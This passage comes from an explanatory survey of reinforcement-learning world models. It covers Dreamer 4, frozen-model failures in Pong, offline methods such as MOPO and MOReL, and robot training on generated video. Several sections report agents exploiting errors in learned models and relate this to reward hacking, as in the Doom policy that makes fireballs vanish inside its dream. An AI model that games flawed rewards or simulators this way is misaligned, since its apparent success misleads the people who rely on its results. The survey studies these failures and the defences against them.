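| 4 passes, trained for large steps | 9.1 | 329 |
| The same, with an improved training loss | 9.1 | 102 |
| Final design | 21.4 | 57 |

The improved loss makes the network predict the clean frame directly and puts more weight on lightly corrupted frames. Most of the later gains came from a more efficient transformer and a better mix of short and long training clips.

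People who played inside Dreamer 4's finished world model completed 14 of 16 test tasks, such as building a wall or riding a boat. They completed 5 in the best earlier Minecraft model, which tended to add large structures the player had never built. Dreamer 4's memory lasts 9.6 seconds, and items in the inventory sometimes change by themselves.

#### Success at each stage

The recordings were 2,541 hours of play by paid contractors. Hafner and colleagues compared Dreamer 4 with four agents that only imitate:

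- VPT, an earlier OpenAI agent, learned from 270,000 hours of YouTube video for which a model had guessed the players' actions.
- The second agent imitated the contractors from scratch.
- The third started from Gemma 3, a model already trained on images and text.
- The fourth was Dreamer 4 itself before the third phase.

Each agent played 1,000 one-hour episodes in new worlds. The table gives the percentage of episodes in which it obtained each item.

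| Item | VPT | Imitation from scratch | Imitation with Gemma 3 | Dreamer 4 before phase 3 | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 84.3 | 97.3 | 98.5 | 99.6 | 99.1 |
| Planks | 65.3 | 95.7 | 98.3 | 99.6 | 98.9 |
| Crafting table | 4.7 | 93.5 | 97.2 | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| Stick | 52.6 | 95.0 | 97.7 | 98.9 | 98.7 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 0.0 | 86.5 | 94.1 | 97.3 | 96.6 |
| Cobblestone | 6.9 | 83.9 | 91.6 | 97.2 | 95.9 |
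| Stone pickaxe | 0.0 | 53.8 | 76.7 | 89.4 | 90.1 |
| Iron ore | 0.1 | 26.5 | 46.3 | 62.9 | 66.7 |
| Furnace | 0.0 | 16.2 | 42.4 | 51.1 | 58.1 |
| Iron ingot | 0.1 | 4.3 | 22.5 | 27.8 | 39.5 |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.0 | 0.6 | 11.2 | 16.9 | 29.0 |
| Diamond | none | none | none | none | 0.7 |

Dreamer 4 found a diamond in seven of its 1,000 episodes and was the first agent to do so without interacting with the game during training. Practice inside the world model made little difference to the early items, which an agent trained only by imitation already obtained almost every time. It raised the success rate for the iron pickaxe from 16.9 to 29.0 per cent and cut the average time to make one from 17 minutes to 13.

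Learning to predict video contributed even more. An agent trained by imitation from scratch made an iron pickaxe in 0.6 per cent of episodes, and one trained by imitation on top of the world model did so in 16.9 per cent, although the world model was also trained on recordings that the first agent was not. A world model can therefore help an agent a great deal before it generates any synthetic experience.

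During the test, all the agents except VPT also received instructions one at a time from a list of 25, such as "mine 10 logs" and "craft 20 planks". The agent trained by imitation on top of the world model made a stone pickaxe in 89 per cent of episodes with the instructions and 38 per cent without them. Hafner and colleagues did not report results without instructions for the agent that practised in the world model.

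#### How much real data Dreamer 4 used

Dreamer 4's 2,541 hours of recordings contain about 183 million steps at 20 frames a second, nearly twice the 100 million real steps that each Dreamer 3 agent took. Dreamer 4's advantage is that its steps came from people playing normally, so no half-trained agent had to act in the game. Dreamer 4 found diamonds in 0.7 per cent of episodes and Dreamer 3 in 0.4 per cent, but these rates don't show which method is better, because Dreamer 4 had longer episodes and harder controls.

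Most of the recordings may not need action labels. When Hafner and colleagues kept all the video but gave the model the players' actions for only 100 hours, its pixel accuracy improved by 85 per cent as much as it did with a full set of labels. They measured only how well the model predicted video, so it is unclear how well a policy trained inside such a model would perform. Training took far more computation than for Dreamer 3, using 256 to 1,024 of Google's TPU chips instead of one graphics processor.

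### New policies inside finished models

A good agent doesn't prove that its world model is a good simulator. In *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026) retrained Dreamer 3, DIAMOND, STORM and two newer agents, TWISTER and Simulus. Their Pong scores, which can range from −21 to 21, were close to the published ones or better. They then froze each trained world model and used it to train a new policy from scratch with the original agent's learning method.

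| World model | Policy trained alongside the model | New policy trained in the finished model |
|---|---|---|
| Dreamer 3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

Each row comes from one training run, but the pattern extends well beyond Pong. Across the 26 games of Atari 100k, the new policy did worse in 23 games with Dreamer 3, 22 each with TWISTER and Simulus, and all 26 with STORM. DIAMOND was left out because it took too much compute. The invented shopping example, in which one generator trains ten agents, assumes that a finished generator can be reused, and that assumption fails for these models.

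Lu and colleagues also let a policy trained in the real game play inside the five models. The ball or the paddle vanished, the ball reversed direction in mid-flight, and in one model the player's actions had no effect. The same models had produced convincing rollouts with the agents' original policies.

One explanation is that the world model only has to be right about what the current policy is doing. When the policy drifts towards a mistake in the model, training on the next batch of real play corrects the mistake. A frozen model can't be corrected this way. Lu and colleagues tested this explanation by freezing the models partway through training while the policies kept learning. Dreamer 3 and DIAMOND got worse and TWISTER got slightly worse, but Simulus did not, and STORM showed no clear trend. So the lack of fresh data explains only part of the gap.

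Dreamer 4's policy also improves when trained in a frozen model. But it can already imitate human play competently when this training starts, and it has to stay close to that play, while the new Pong policies began with random moves and had no such limit. Dreamer 4 had far more data too, 2,541 hours compared with about two for each Atari agent.

Pong also provides a cleaner test of visual detail than DIAMOND did. If the ball covers two pixels of a 64-by-64 frame, it makes up 0.05 per cent of the image, so a model can fail to reproduce it with almost no increase in its training loss. Lu and colleagues added a term that measures the error on the ball's pixels alone. They trained each type of model with and without this term on the same 100,000 recorded steps, then trained new policies on the generated images. With the term, the average score rose from −19.2 to −13.4 for Dreamer 3's model, from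 −9.6 to −1.0 for DIAMOND's, from −20.3 to −8.3 for TWISTER's and from −16.8 to −5.1 for Simulus's.

These gains are probably somewhat too large, because Lu and colleagues tried three weights for the new term and chose the best one using the same scores they reported. The method also requires someone to know in advance which object matters. STORM's model stayed at −21 with every weight, because its main fault was that the paddle did not respond properly to the player's actions.

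## Policies that exploit a wrong model, and the defences

A policy can earn a high return in a model simply because the model is wrong. The standard example comes from Ha and Schmidhuber's *World Models* (2018), in which an agent played a level of the video game Doom where monsters across a room shoot fireballs at it. The score is the number of steps the agent survives, up to 2,100 (about a minute), and an average of 750 counts as solving the level.

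Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 rollouts of an agent acting at random. They used these to train one network to compress each frame into 64 numbers and another to predict the next frame's numbers and whether the agent dies. They then trained a policy with only 1,088 weights entirely inside this model, which they called a dream.

In early experiments, the policy found a way of moving that kept the monsters from firing in some rollouts. When a fireball started to form, the policy could make it vanish by moving in a certain way. Neither trick works in the real game. The policy's inputs included the predicting network's memory, so it could learn which movements pushed that memory into a state without fireballs.

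Ha and Schmidhuber made such tricks harder to find by making the dream more random. Their network predicts a spread of possible next frames, and a temperature setting controls how much the sampled frame varies.

| Temperature | Average score in the dream | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

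Random play survives 210 steps in the real game, so training at the two lowest temperatures gave no improvement. At a temperature of 0.1, the monsters in the dream never fired, so the agent had nothing to learn. At 1.15, the policy survived longer in the real game than in the dream, which was harder. At 1.3, the dream was too hard for the agent to learn well. Ha and Schmidhuber could identify the best temperature only by testing the policies in the real game.

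### Why training finds errors that tests miss

Suppose the only fault in the model of the online shop is that it gives a reward of 1 for buying a discontinued item. Customers in the recordings did this once in every 10,000 clicks. A test on 1,000 recorded clicks would have a 90 per cent chance of missing the fault, and the model would look almost perfect.

The fault affected 0.01 per cent of the recorded clicks, so a policy that practises for 2 million generated steps will encounter it about 200 times, even if it clicks as the customers did. Each time, the reward is higher than expected, so the update makes the purchase more likely. Eventually the agent buys a discontinued item on every trip, and its whole return depends on the fault.

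Underestimates are less noticeable. If the model wrongly gives a good pair of sneakers a reward of 0, the policy stops buying them and the error no longer affects its predicted return. Training therefore moves the policy towards actions the model overestimates and away from those it underestimates.

The policy that a model rates highest tends to be overrated, even when the model's errors average out to zero. Suppose 1,000 policies are all worth exactly 50, and the model's estimate of each has a random error with a standard deviation of 2. The highest estimate will be about 56.5.

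Nothing inside a faulty model corrects its errors. In Sutton's changing mazes, the agent learned that its usual route had closed when it didn't receive the expected reward, but a faulty model still supplies that reward. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which retells the Doom example, describes the agent as optimising against a neural network's quirks.

### Two policies in the wrong order

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives model exploitation a formal definition. A model is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that π earns more in reality and π′ earns more in the model:

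J(π) > J(π′) and Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π)

Here J is the return in the real environment and Ĵ is the return in the model. The definition depends only on how J and Ĵ rank the policies. A model that halves every return is badly wrong about their size, but its best policy is still the best one in reality.

A small model error can reverse the ranking of two policies. Suppose a machine earns a reward of 1 for every step it keeps running. Running it in mode A is safe, while mode B has a 1 per cent chance at each step of breaking it permanently. The model swaps the two, treating B as safe and A as risky. Each predicted probability is off by at most 1 percentage point, yet always using mode B earns the most reward in the model.

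| Discount γ | Real return with mode A | Real return with mode B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 9.2 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 50 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 91 |

This is the example the paper uses to prove its main bound, with numbers filled in. The same 1 per cent error reduces the return by 8 per cent at a short horizon and by 91 per cent at a long one.

The paper's central theorem is that a model is almost always exploitable when there are many policies to choose from. The theorem applies to any set that contains some policy and all the policies close to it, meaning those with slightly different action probabilities. On such a set, a model is exploitable unless the policies' returns have the same order in the model as in reality, or all the policies have the same return in one of the two.

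The proof looks at small changes to a policy. At any policy, one direction of change raises the real return fastest, and one raises the model's return fastest. If these directions differ, some small change raises one return and lowers the other, so the model's return puts the old and new policies in the wrong order. The order can be right everywhere only if the directions match everywhere. Restricting the agent to a small region of policies doesn't help, because the return is a ratio of polynomials in the action probabilities, and agreement throughout one region would force agreement everywhere. The theorem therefore also holds for policies close to optimal and for almost deterministic ones.

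Reward hacking is a closely related failure, in which the agent optimises a reward function that doesn't fully capture what its designer wants. Skalse and colleagues defined it in 2022 as a case where two reward functions rank a pair of policies in opposite orders, and proved it nearly unavoidable. The newer theorem covers both failures, because it applies to any two ways of assigning returns to policies.

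Any case of model exploitation can be turned into a case of reward hacking by keeping the real environment and choosing a reward function that ranks the two policies being compared as the model did. Some cases of reward hacking cannot be turned into model exploitation. For example, one reward function might give a reward of 1 for every press of the left button, and another might give 1 for every press of the right. A mistake about what happens after a press could not cause this difference, because the rewards depend only on the presses.

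### The safe horizon

Many reversals are too small to matter, so the paper calls a model ε-exploitable only if one policy is better than another by more than ε in reality but worse by more than ε in the model. Exploitation in this narrower sense is avoidable if the agent doesn't look too far ahead.

The argument starts from Lobel and Parr's version of the simulation lemma. Let h be the effective horizon, 1/(1−γ), and let δ be the largest share of probability that the model misplaces in a single step. With rewards between 0 and 1 that the model predicts perfectly, it misjudges the return of any policy by at most

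B = h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ)

If reality and the model disagree about two policies by more than ε each, the errors in the two returns must add up to more than 2ε. At least one error is then larger than ε, so B must be larger than ε too. Setting B equal to ε and solving for h gives the safe horizon:

H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

| Largest error per step, δ | Safe horizon for ε = 1 | Safe horizon for ε = 5 |
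|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.5 | 13 |
| 1% | 11 | 25 |
| 0.1% | 33 | 74 |
| 0.01% | 101 | 227 |

With a model error of 1 per cent and a tolerance of 1, the guarantee holds up to an effective horizon of 11, or a discount of about 0.91. The more usual discount of 0.99 requires an error of about 0.01 per cent. Making the model 100 times as accurate lengthens the safe horizon only about tenfold. A simpler, slightly stricter rule is to keep the effective horizon h below √(ε/δ), where ε is the tolerance and δ is the model error.

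Nobody can improve the formula without further assumptions, because the machine with two modes reaches the limit exactly. But the formula describes the worst case, and practitioners can rarely measure δ. At Dreamer 3's effective horizon of about 333, with rewards between 0 and 1, the formula guarantees a tolerance of 1 only if the error is below about 1 in 110,000 in every situation. Dreamer 3 learned a wide range of tasks, though its world model was very probably never that accurate.

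The theorem also doesn't establish whether training will find the pair of policies that the model ranks in the wrong order. Both may be poor policies that training soon leaves behind. If both are within 1 per cent of the best real return, choosing the wrong one loses at most 1 per cent of that return. The theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions. It doesn't directly cover a policy network with fewer weights than the environment has states, because such a network can't adjust its behaviour in each state separately, but the paper reports reversals even among policies with a single adjustable number.

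Those tests used a three-state environment where the return can't exceed 10. One altered model had an error δ of 0.14 and ranked all the tested policies correctly, although the formula allowed for a reversal of 5.6. Another had a δ of 0.81, and its worst reversal was 0.66, while the formula allowed for 8.8. A third was more accurate than the second, with a δ of 0.64, but its worst reversal was 4.35, and the formula allowed for 8.5. How much a policy can gain from a model's errors thus depends heavily on where the errors are, which a single accuracy figure doesn't show.

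### Defences when the agent can still collect real data

Short rollouts limit how far a policy can travel towards an error in the model. With rollouts of at most 15 steps, MBPO's returns in the model closely matched its real returns on the one-legged Hopper. But a fixed length treats the model as equally accurate everywhere. MACURA, introduced in *Trust the Model Where It Trusts Itself* (Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues, 2024), varies the length. It compares the next-state predictions of every pair of networks in an ensemble and ends the rollout when the average disagreement passes a threshold. Rollouts can therefore be long in familiar regions and stop quickly elsewhere.

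The guarantee behind MACURA counts only the model's errors inside the trusted region. It requires a rollout to stop as soon as either the model or the real environment would leave that region. The agent can't observe what the real environment would have done, so in practice MACURA checks only whether the model would leave. MACURA beat earlier methods of its type on MuJoCo tasks, but Barkley and Fridovich-Keil found that it failed on humanoid-stand until they repaired the underlying model.

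That failure shows the main weakness of ensembles. They protect against errors that only one network makes, but on humanoid-stand all the networks had learned the same wrong reward, so their agreement made it seem reliable.

Disagreement can still be a useful warning. *Dream-MPC* (Spieler and Behnke, 2026) studied agents that plan with a world model and estimate values with an ensemble of critics. On a task in which a simulated dog has to run, episodes where the critics disagreed more had much lower returns, with a rank correlation between −0.80 and −0.93 depending on how the agent chose its actions. Disagreement correlated less strongly with the size of the error in the value estimates, at 0.46 to 0.68.

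Spieler and Behnke subtracted a penalty for disagreement from the value of each plan, with mixed results. On a running humanoid, removing the penalty lowered the return from 531 to 524, well within the variation between runs. When they added the penalty to TD-MPC2's standard planner, performance fell on all three benchmarks. They found the penalty more useful when their own planner also collected the training data.

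Adding randomness to the model, as in the Doom experiment, works against exploits that need a precise sequence of movements. It does little against a consistent error, such as a reward of 1 for sneakers of the wrong colour. Too much randomness also trains the agent for conditions it won't meet in the real environment.

New real data corrects the model's errors. If the shopping agent buys a discontinued item in the real shop and gets no reward, the next version of the model can learn from that purchase. The drawback is that the agent has to make the mistake in the real shop first. New data also doesn't solve the whole problem, as the Pong experiments with frozen world models showed.

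### Penalties for offline learning

In offline reinforcement learning, no new data corrects the model. Even so, a model without special protection can do fairly well. In *MOReL*, Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020) trained policies in such models, learned from a fixed dataset, and matched some of the leading methods that use no model. On three of their four simulated robots, however, performance could fall sharply after a few hundred policy updates, which suggested that the policy had begun to exploit the model.

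The usual defence is pessimism, which means treating unfamiliar situations as worse than the model predicts. Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, subtract a penalty from each predicted reward:

r̃(s, a) = r̂(s, a) − λu(s, a)

Here r̂ is the predicted reward, u is the model's estimated error for that state and action, and λ sets the size of the penalty. Suppose the model predicts a reward of 1 for an unfamiliar item (u = 0.4) and 0.75 for a familiar one (u = 0.05). With λ = 1, the penalised rewards are 0.60 and 0.70, so the agent buys the familiar item.

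The penalty follows from an exact formula for the gap between a policy's return in the model and its real return. At each step of a rollout in the model, the gap grows by the difference between the real value of the state the model predicts and the real value of the state that would have followed in reality. If u is at least as large as the model's error, and c is large enough to cover the possible values, each step adds at most γcu. Subtracting that amount from every reward makes the return in the model an underestimate of the real return.

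It follows that for any policy π, the policy that MOPO learns has a real return of at least

J(π) − 2λε_u(π)

where ε_u(π) is the discounted sum of u along π's rollouts in the model. Suppose a cautious policy would earn 80 with a total penalty λε_u of 5, and a bold one would earn 100 with a total penalty of 20. The bold policy guarantees a return of only 60, but the cautious one guarantees 70, so MOPO's policy must earn at least 70. The policy that collected the data usually has a small penalty, because the model is accurate where it has data. MOPO should therefore do at least about as well as that policy.

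The guarantee doesn't carry over fully to the working algorithm. With rewards up to 1 and a discount of 0.99, the theory sets λ at 99, so an estimated error of 0.01 would cancel almost all of the largest possible reward. Yu and colleagues instead choose λ by hand. They also can't compute a true upper limit on the error, so they use the largest standard deviation that any network in the ensemble predicts. *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, by contrast, says that MOPO-style methods typically measure disagreement between the networks. A network can predict a large standard deviation because the environment is random, even if it was trained on plenty of data.

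MOPO scored higher than plain MBPO on 11 of 12 datasets in the D4RL benchmark. The table shows scores on the three datasets that mix data from a fully trained policy with data from a weaker one, on a scale where an expert scores 100.

| Robot | Imitating the data | MBPO | MOPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 36 | 10 | 63 |
| Hopper | 112 | 56 | 24 |
| Walker2d | 6 | 8 | 45 |

On Hopper, an agent that copied the data did far better than MOPO. *Reinforcement Learning based control of Cancer Chemotherapy treatments* (2026) similarly notes that MOPO often fails to reach expert performance even when the dataset contains it.

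A model is more useful when the task differs from the one in the data. Yu and colleagues took recordings of a robot learning to run and changed the rewards so that it had to jump as well. The best recorded attempt scored 1,809 under the new rewards. MOPO reached 4,017 and MBPO 2,971, while the best method without a model reached 1,070. On a similar task, where a four-legged robot had to run at an angle, MOPO reached 2,531 and MBPO only 14.

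MOReL, the method of Kidambi and colleagues, replaces the sliding penalty with a cut-off. It trains four networks and measures the largest distance between any two of their predictions. If the distance is above a threshold, the agent enters a halting state, where it receives a negative reward at every step from then on. With a reward of −1 and a discount of 0.99, the discounted return from that state is −100. Yu and colleagues argue that a sliding penalty is more flexible, because a policy can take a few risky steps and then return to familiar states.

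The theory for MOReL also bounds how far the learned policy may fall short when the best policy would at some point enter a region the data doesn't cover, even with unlimited data from the recorded policy. With rewards between −1 and 1 and a discount of 0.99, the shortfall can be up to 200 × 0.99^T, where T is the step at which the best policy enters that region. This is about 1.3 if T is 500 and 121 if T is 50, out of a possible range of 200. Kidambi and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, no offline algorithm can do much better.

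MOReL learned steadily where the unprotected version had collapsed, and the return in its pessimistic model never greatly exceeded the real return. Its average score on the 12 D4RL datasets was 64, compared with 37 for MOPO. Data quality still mattered greatly. On the four-legged Ant, MOReL reached a return of 3,663 with data from a partly trained policy but only 1,001 with data from a random one.

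*COMBO* (2021) trains the critic on both recorded and generated transitions but lowers the critic's values for states and actions that the recorded data doesn't support. This avoids estimating the model's uncertainty, since such estimates can be unreliable with neural networks. As with all these methods, someone has to decide how strong the pessimism should be, and the best setting differs between datasets. The obvious way to choose is to try several policies in the real environment, which offline learning is supposed to avoid.

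### Failure with a perfect model

If these penalties work by guarding against the model's errors, a perfect model should make them unnecessary. Sims, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Edge-of-Reach Problem in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by replacing the learned model with the simulator that produced the data. A perfect model has no uncertainty, so all the penalties become zero. The table gives D4RL scores for MOBILE, a leading method with an uncertainty penalty, and for RAVL, the alternative Sims and colleagues propose. "Medium" data comes from a partly trained policy, and "medium-expert" data adds recordings of a better one.

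| Dataset | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, perfect model | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 75 | 72 | 79 | 76 |
| Hopper, medium | 107 | 17 | 91 | 102 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 113 | 6 | 110 | 107 |
| Walker2d, medium | 88 | 7 | 86 | 101 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 115 | 8 | 116 | 104 |

MOBILE's performance collapsed on Hopper and Walker2d when it was given a perfect model. Sims and colleagues trace this to the short rollouts. Suppose the recorded shopping trips include item pages but never the page of customer photos behind them, and each rollout lasts one step. A rollout can reach the photo page, but it always ends there. To update the value of clicking through to the photos, the critic uses its estimate of the return from the photo page. No transition in the training data starts on that page, so the critic never corrects this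 estimate. If the estimate is 5 when the largest possible return is 1, the agent learns to go to the photo page.

Sims and colleagues call a state edge-of-reach if a rollout can arrive there only on its last step. Longer rollouts move the edge further away but don't necessarily remove it. A perfect model doesn't help, because no rollout continues past these states to use its predictions of what happens next. Training steers the policy toward the edge-of-reach states whose value is overestimated, just as it steers the policy toward model errors that make outcomes look better than they are.

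They confirmed the explanation in a simple two-dimensional environment, using 10-step rollouts where a full episode has 30 steps. Training collapsed even though the model was exact. When they supplied the correct values for only the edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4 per cent of the states in training, the agent learned the task.

RAVL keeps the short rollouts but trains several critics and uses the lowest of their estimates. The estimates are similar for states the critics have trained on and differ for states they haven't, so taking the lowest gives more conservative values where the estimates are least reliable.

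According to Sims and colleagues, the older penalties worked largely by accident. A model is usually most uncertain far from the data, where most edge-of-reach states also are, so a penalty on uncertainty discourages the agent from going there. In their measurements, the penalties tended to be larger where RAVL's critics disagreed more. They also checked whether ordinary model exploitation could explain the critic's enormous values on D4RL. That would have required rewards of around 100 million, but the model's rewards stayed below 10 and were no higher than the real ones.

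This is strong evidence about D4RL, where learned models are very accurate. It is weaker evidence about harder environments, where model errors may matter more, and for those Sims and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of pessimism. The collapse may also be less relevant to MOReL as Kidambi and colleagues ran it, because they trained the policy with an on-policy gradient method instead of MBPO's critic updates.

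Penalties for uncertainty remain in use. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) combines MOPO's penalty with PPO to train policies for real robots from recorded data. The penalty is based on disagreement between models, a kind of uncertainty that more data would reduce. PPO's small updates also restrain the policy. Dreamer 4 instead keeps its policy close to the behaviour of the recorded players.

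### Predicted and actual returns

Policies do not always exploit a wrong model. Spieler and Behnke compared predicted and actual returns on Acrobot Swingup, where the agent has to swing a two-part pendulum upright. The pendulum's motion is hard to predict because small differences grow quickly. Over three training runs, with ten test episodes each, the predicted and actual returns differed only slightly.

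Spieler and Behnke offer two likely reasons. The agent predicted only 15 steps ahead and planned again after every action, so each real observation replaced the previous prediction before its errors could grow. The agent also kept collecting real data during training. A policy trained in a frozen model has neither correction, so the result is weak evidence about that case. The result also comes from a single task, and Spieler and Behnke acknowledge that models of other environments may be less accurate.

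Shmueli and Shperberg's safety experiments used similarly short rollouts, but their world models almost always predicted too little cost, which is the error that exploitation would produce. Short rollouts are therefore not enough on their own to keep predictions accurate.

Errors don't always favour the policy. Spieler and Behnke found that TD-MPC2's value estimates on the dog-running task were too high early in training and too low by the end, whereas constant exploitation would have kept them too high.

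## Training robots on generated video

Developers can't speed up a robot's physical environment or reset it with a line of code. After each attempt, someone has to put the objects back, deal with any failure and keep the hardware running (World Labs, *Building Worlds That Train Robots*, 2026). This work also limits how much researchers test on physical robots. *World-VLA-Loop* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) measured success over 500 attempts in a simulated benchmark but only 30 on a physical robot.

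Hand-written simulators avoid the expense of training on real robots, but they handle towels, liquids and tools poorly. Video models learn how such things move from millions of internet clips, and researchers use these models to train robots in two ways.

A video model can generate training data for a robot policy or serve as its training environment. To generate data, the model takes a starting image and an instruction, such as "pour the water", and produces a clip of a robot doing it. The clip has no action labels, so another model has to infer the actions, and the policy then learns by imitation. When used as an environment, the video model predicts the frames that follow the policy's actions, as Dreamer 4's world model does for Minecraft.

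Generated video used as a data source only has to show the task done correctly, and a developer can throw away bad clips. If it serves as a training environment, it also has to show what happens when the robot does something wrong, or the policy will earn rewards for its mistakes.

### Turning clips into demonstrations

Jang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *DreamGen*, a project led by NVIDIA, used a video model as a data source in four steps:

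1. They fine-tuned a video model on recordings of people steering the target robot by remote control. They trained only a small set of added weights, so that the model kept what it had learned from internet video.
2. They photographed new starting scenes and had the model generate clips from each photo and a written instruction.
3. An inverse dynamics model, which takes two frames and predicts the actions between them, labelled the clips. It had learned from robot recordings that include the true actions.
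4. A policy learned to produce those actions from the images and the instruction. The clips contain no joint readings, so the policy received zeros in their place.

They tried this on nine real tasks, such as folding a towel and hammering. The table gives average scores for NVIDIA's robot policy GR00T N1. "Few" means 10 to 13 real demonstrations per task (25 for folding), and "many" means 100 (40 to 50 for the SO-100).

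| Robot | Few real demonstrations | Few, plus generated clips | Many real demonstrations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR1 humanoid, 4 tasks | 37% | 46% | 69% |
| Franka arm, 3 tasks | 23% | 37% | 57% |
| SO-100 arm, 2 tasks | 21% | 45.5% | 38% |

Each humanoid policy had ten attempts per task, with partial credit for steps such as picking up the hammer. Chance could explain a nine-point gain over 40 attempts, but the scores rose on all three robots. An older type of policy improved less on the humanoid, from 22 to 27 per cent, and got worse at hammering.

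A larger test in RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen with 24 tasks, gives a better idea of what a generated clip is worth.

| Human demonstrations | Success without clips | Success with 240,000 clips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 21% |
| 720 | 17% | 23% |
| 2,400 | 32% | 40% |
| 7,200 | 50% | 58% |

The 240,000 clips added 6 to 8 points, while increasing the number of human demonstrations from 2,400 to 7,200 added about 18. Generating the clips took 54 hours on 1,500 graphics processors, or about 20 minutes of processor time per clip.

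Generated clips helped more with tasks that nobody had demonstrated. Jang and colleagues fine-tuned the video model on 2,884 recordings of the humanoid picking things up and putting them down in one laboratory. They generated 50 clips for each of 14 new behaviours, such as opening a microwave, and trained the policy on the clips alone. It scored 43.2 per cent. A policy trained on the original recordings scored 11.2 per cent, some of it from partial credit. On 13 tasks in unfamiliar places, the policy trained on clips scored 28.5 per cent and the other scored 0.

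The video model had been trained on footage of people opening microwaves, unlike a generator trained only on a replay buffer. But the results ranged from 10 per cent for closing a lunchbox to 95 per cent for watering flowers.

### Checking the clips in a physics simulator

An inverse dynamics model labels any clip with actions, even one in which the gripper misses an object and the object rises anyway. *Grounded-Dreamer* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a physics simulator to remove such clips. Its software rebuilds the task in simulation from a photo of the scene and one to four photos of the objects. A language model then writes scripts that carry out the simulated task 100 to 150 times, and the video model and the inverse dynamics model train on these attempts.

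The video model then generates clips from realistic starting images. The software replays the recovered actions in the simulator, and the policy trains only on those that complete the task.

Jiang and colleagues tested the result on a real Franka arm, with 20 attempts at each of seven tasks. These are average success rates for π0.5, a robot policy already trained on a lot of other robot data.

| Training data for each task | Familiar setting | Changed setting |
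|---|---|---|
| Raw simulation | 9% | |
| 5 real demonstrations | 14% | |
| 50 real demonstrations | 64% | 16% |
| 50 checked clips | 55% | 49% |
| 50 checked clips and a few real demonstrations | 66% | |

Training on the checked clips worked almost as well as training on the same number of real demonstrations, and no one had to steer the robot. The clips' advantage in changed settings is harder to interpret, because Jiang and colleagues used an image editor to vary the lighting, backgrounds and tablecloths in the clips' starting images, while the real demonstrations had no such variety. Editing the real recordings in the same way might have closed part of the gap.

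Average success fell from 55 to 42 per cent when a fifth of the training clips had failed the check, and to 24 per cent when half had. Adding clips helped little beyond about 150 per task.

### Reinforcement learning inside a video model

Liu and colleagues used a video model as the training environment for OpenVLA-OFT, a vision-language-action model, meaning a policy that takes camera images and a written instruction and produces robot commands. Their loop has four stages:

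1. They record about 50 successful and 50 nearly successful attempts at each real task. In a near-success, the gripper is slightly out of place and the attempt fails.
2. The video model learns to predict the next 24 frames from 24 actions, and also whether the robot has succeeded. It has already trained on 35,000 simulated attempts at other tasks.
3. The policy practises inside the video model. GRPO compares groups of eight attempts, using the predicted success as the reward.
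4. The improved policy runs on the real robot, and its successes and failures join the video model's training data for the next round.

To predict success, Liu and colleagues added a small network that works from the video model's internal representation of the frames. The two train together on the loss

L = L_video + λ Σ (r̂ₜ − rₜ)²

where r̂ₜ is the predicted reward at step t, rₜ is the recorded one (1 for success, 0 for failure), and λ sets the weight of the reward error. Training on rewards also made the video more accurate, because the model had to represent the small differences that separate success from failure.

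The table gives the number of successes in 30 attempts on the real robot.

| Task | Before | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cup on a plate | 4 (13%) | 11 (37%) | 15 (50%) |
| Push a cube into a dustpan | 8 (27%) | 12 (40%) | 16 (53%) |

Four more successes in 30 attempts could be luck, but both tasks improved in both rounds, and the cup task's total gain is large enough that luck is unlikely to explain it. The policy restarted from its original weights in the second round, so the further gain probably came from the better video model.

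The first round's model did not accurately simulate the mistake of moving in front of the cube, and the policy exploited this. After the policy's real attempts were added to the training data, the next policy pushed more precisely.

Training on near-successes was essential to the model's accuracy. Liu and colleagues gave the model the actions from recorded real attempts and checked whether its video ended in the same outcome. It did in 90 per cent of 50 attempts with the cup and 84 per cent of 50 with the cube. When they left near-successes out of training, the match rate in a real-robot test was 54 per cent, barely better than chance.

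On six simulated tasks, practice in the video model raised average success from 83 to 96 per cent. Training in the simulator reached about 99 per cent, but that average covers the larger sets of tasks from which the six were drawn. Practice in the video model is slow, taking 25 to 35 hours per task. The video also becomes too blurry to use after about 300 frames, which rules out long tasks.

*Do Robotic World Models Really Follow Actions?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares two video models. CtrlWorld was trained only on expert demonstrations. The paper's own model, WorldSync, was also trained on simulated mistakes and random movements, with extra losses that tie the video to the robot's motion. The researchers improved the same starting policies with each model and gave every policy 25 real attempts per task.

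| Task | Real demonstrations | Before | With CtrlWorld | With WorldSync |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking cups (two rounds) | 200 | 48% | 56% | 68% |
| Packing a box | 200 | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| Moving bread from a toaster | 300 | 76% | 84% | 96% |
| Collecting pens | 500 | 72% | 64% | 88% |

Over all 100 attempts, the success rate was 59 per cent before training, 61 after training with CtrlWorld and 78 with WorldSync. Practice in a video model trained only on expert data may therefore help very little, and the pen policy got worse. Even the experience WorldSync generated was mostly unusable in a simulated test, where automatic filters kept only 553 of its first 3,000 imagined rollouts.

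### What generated video gets wrong

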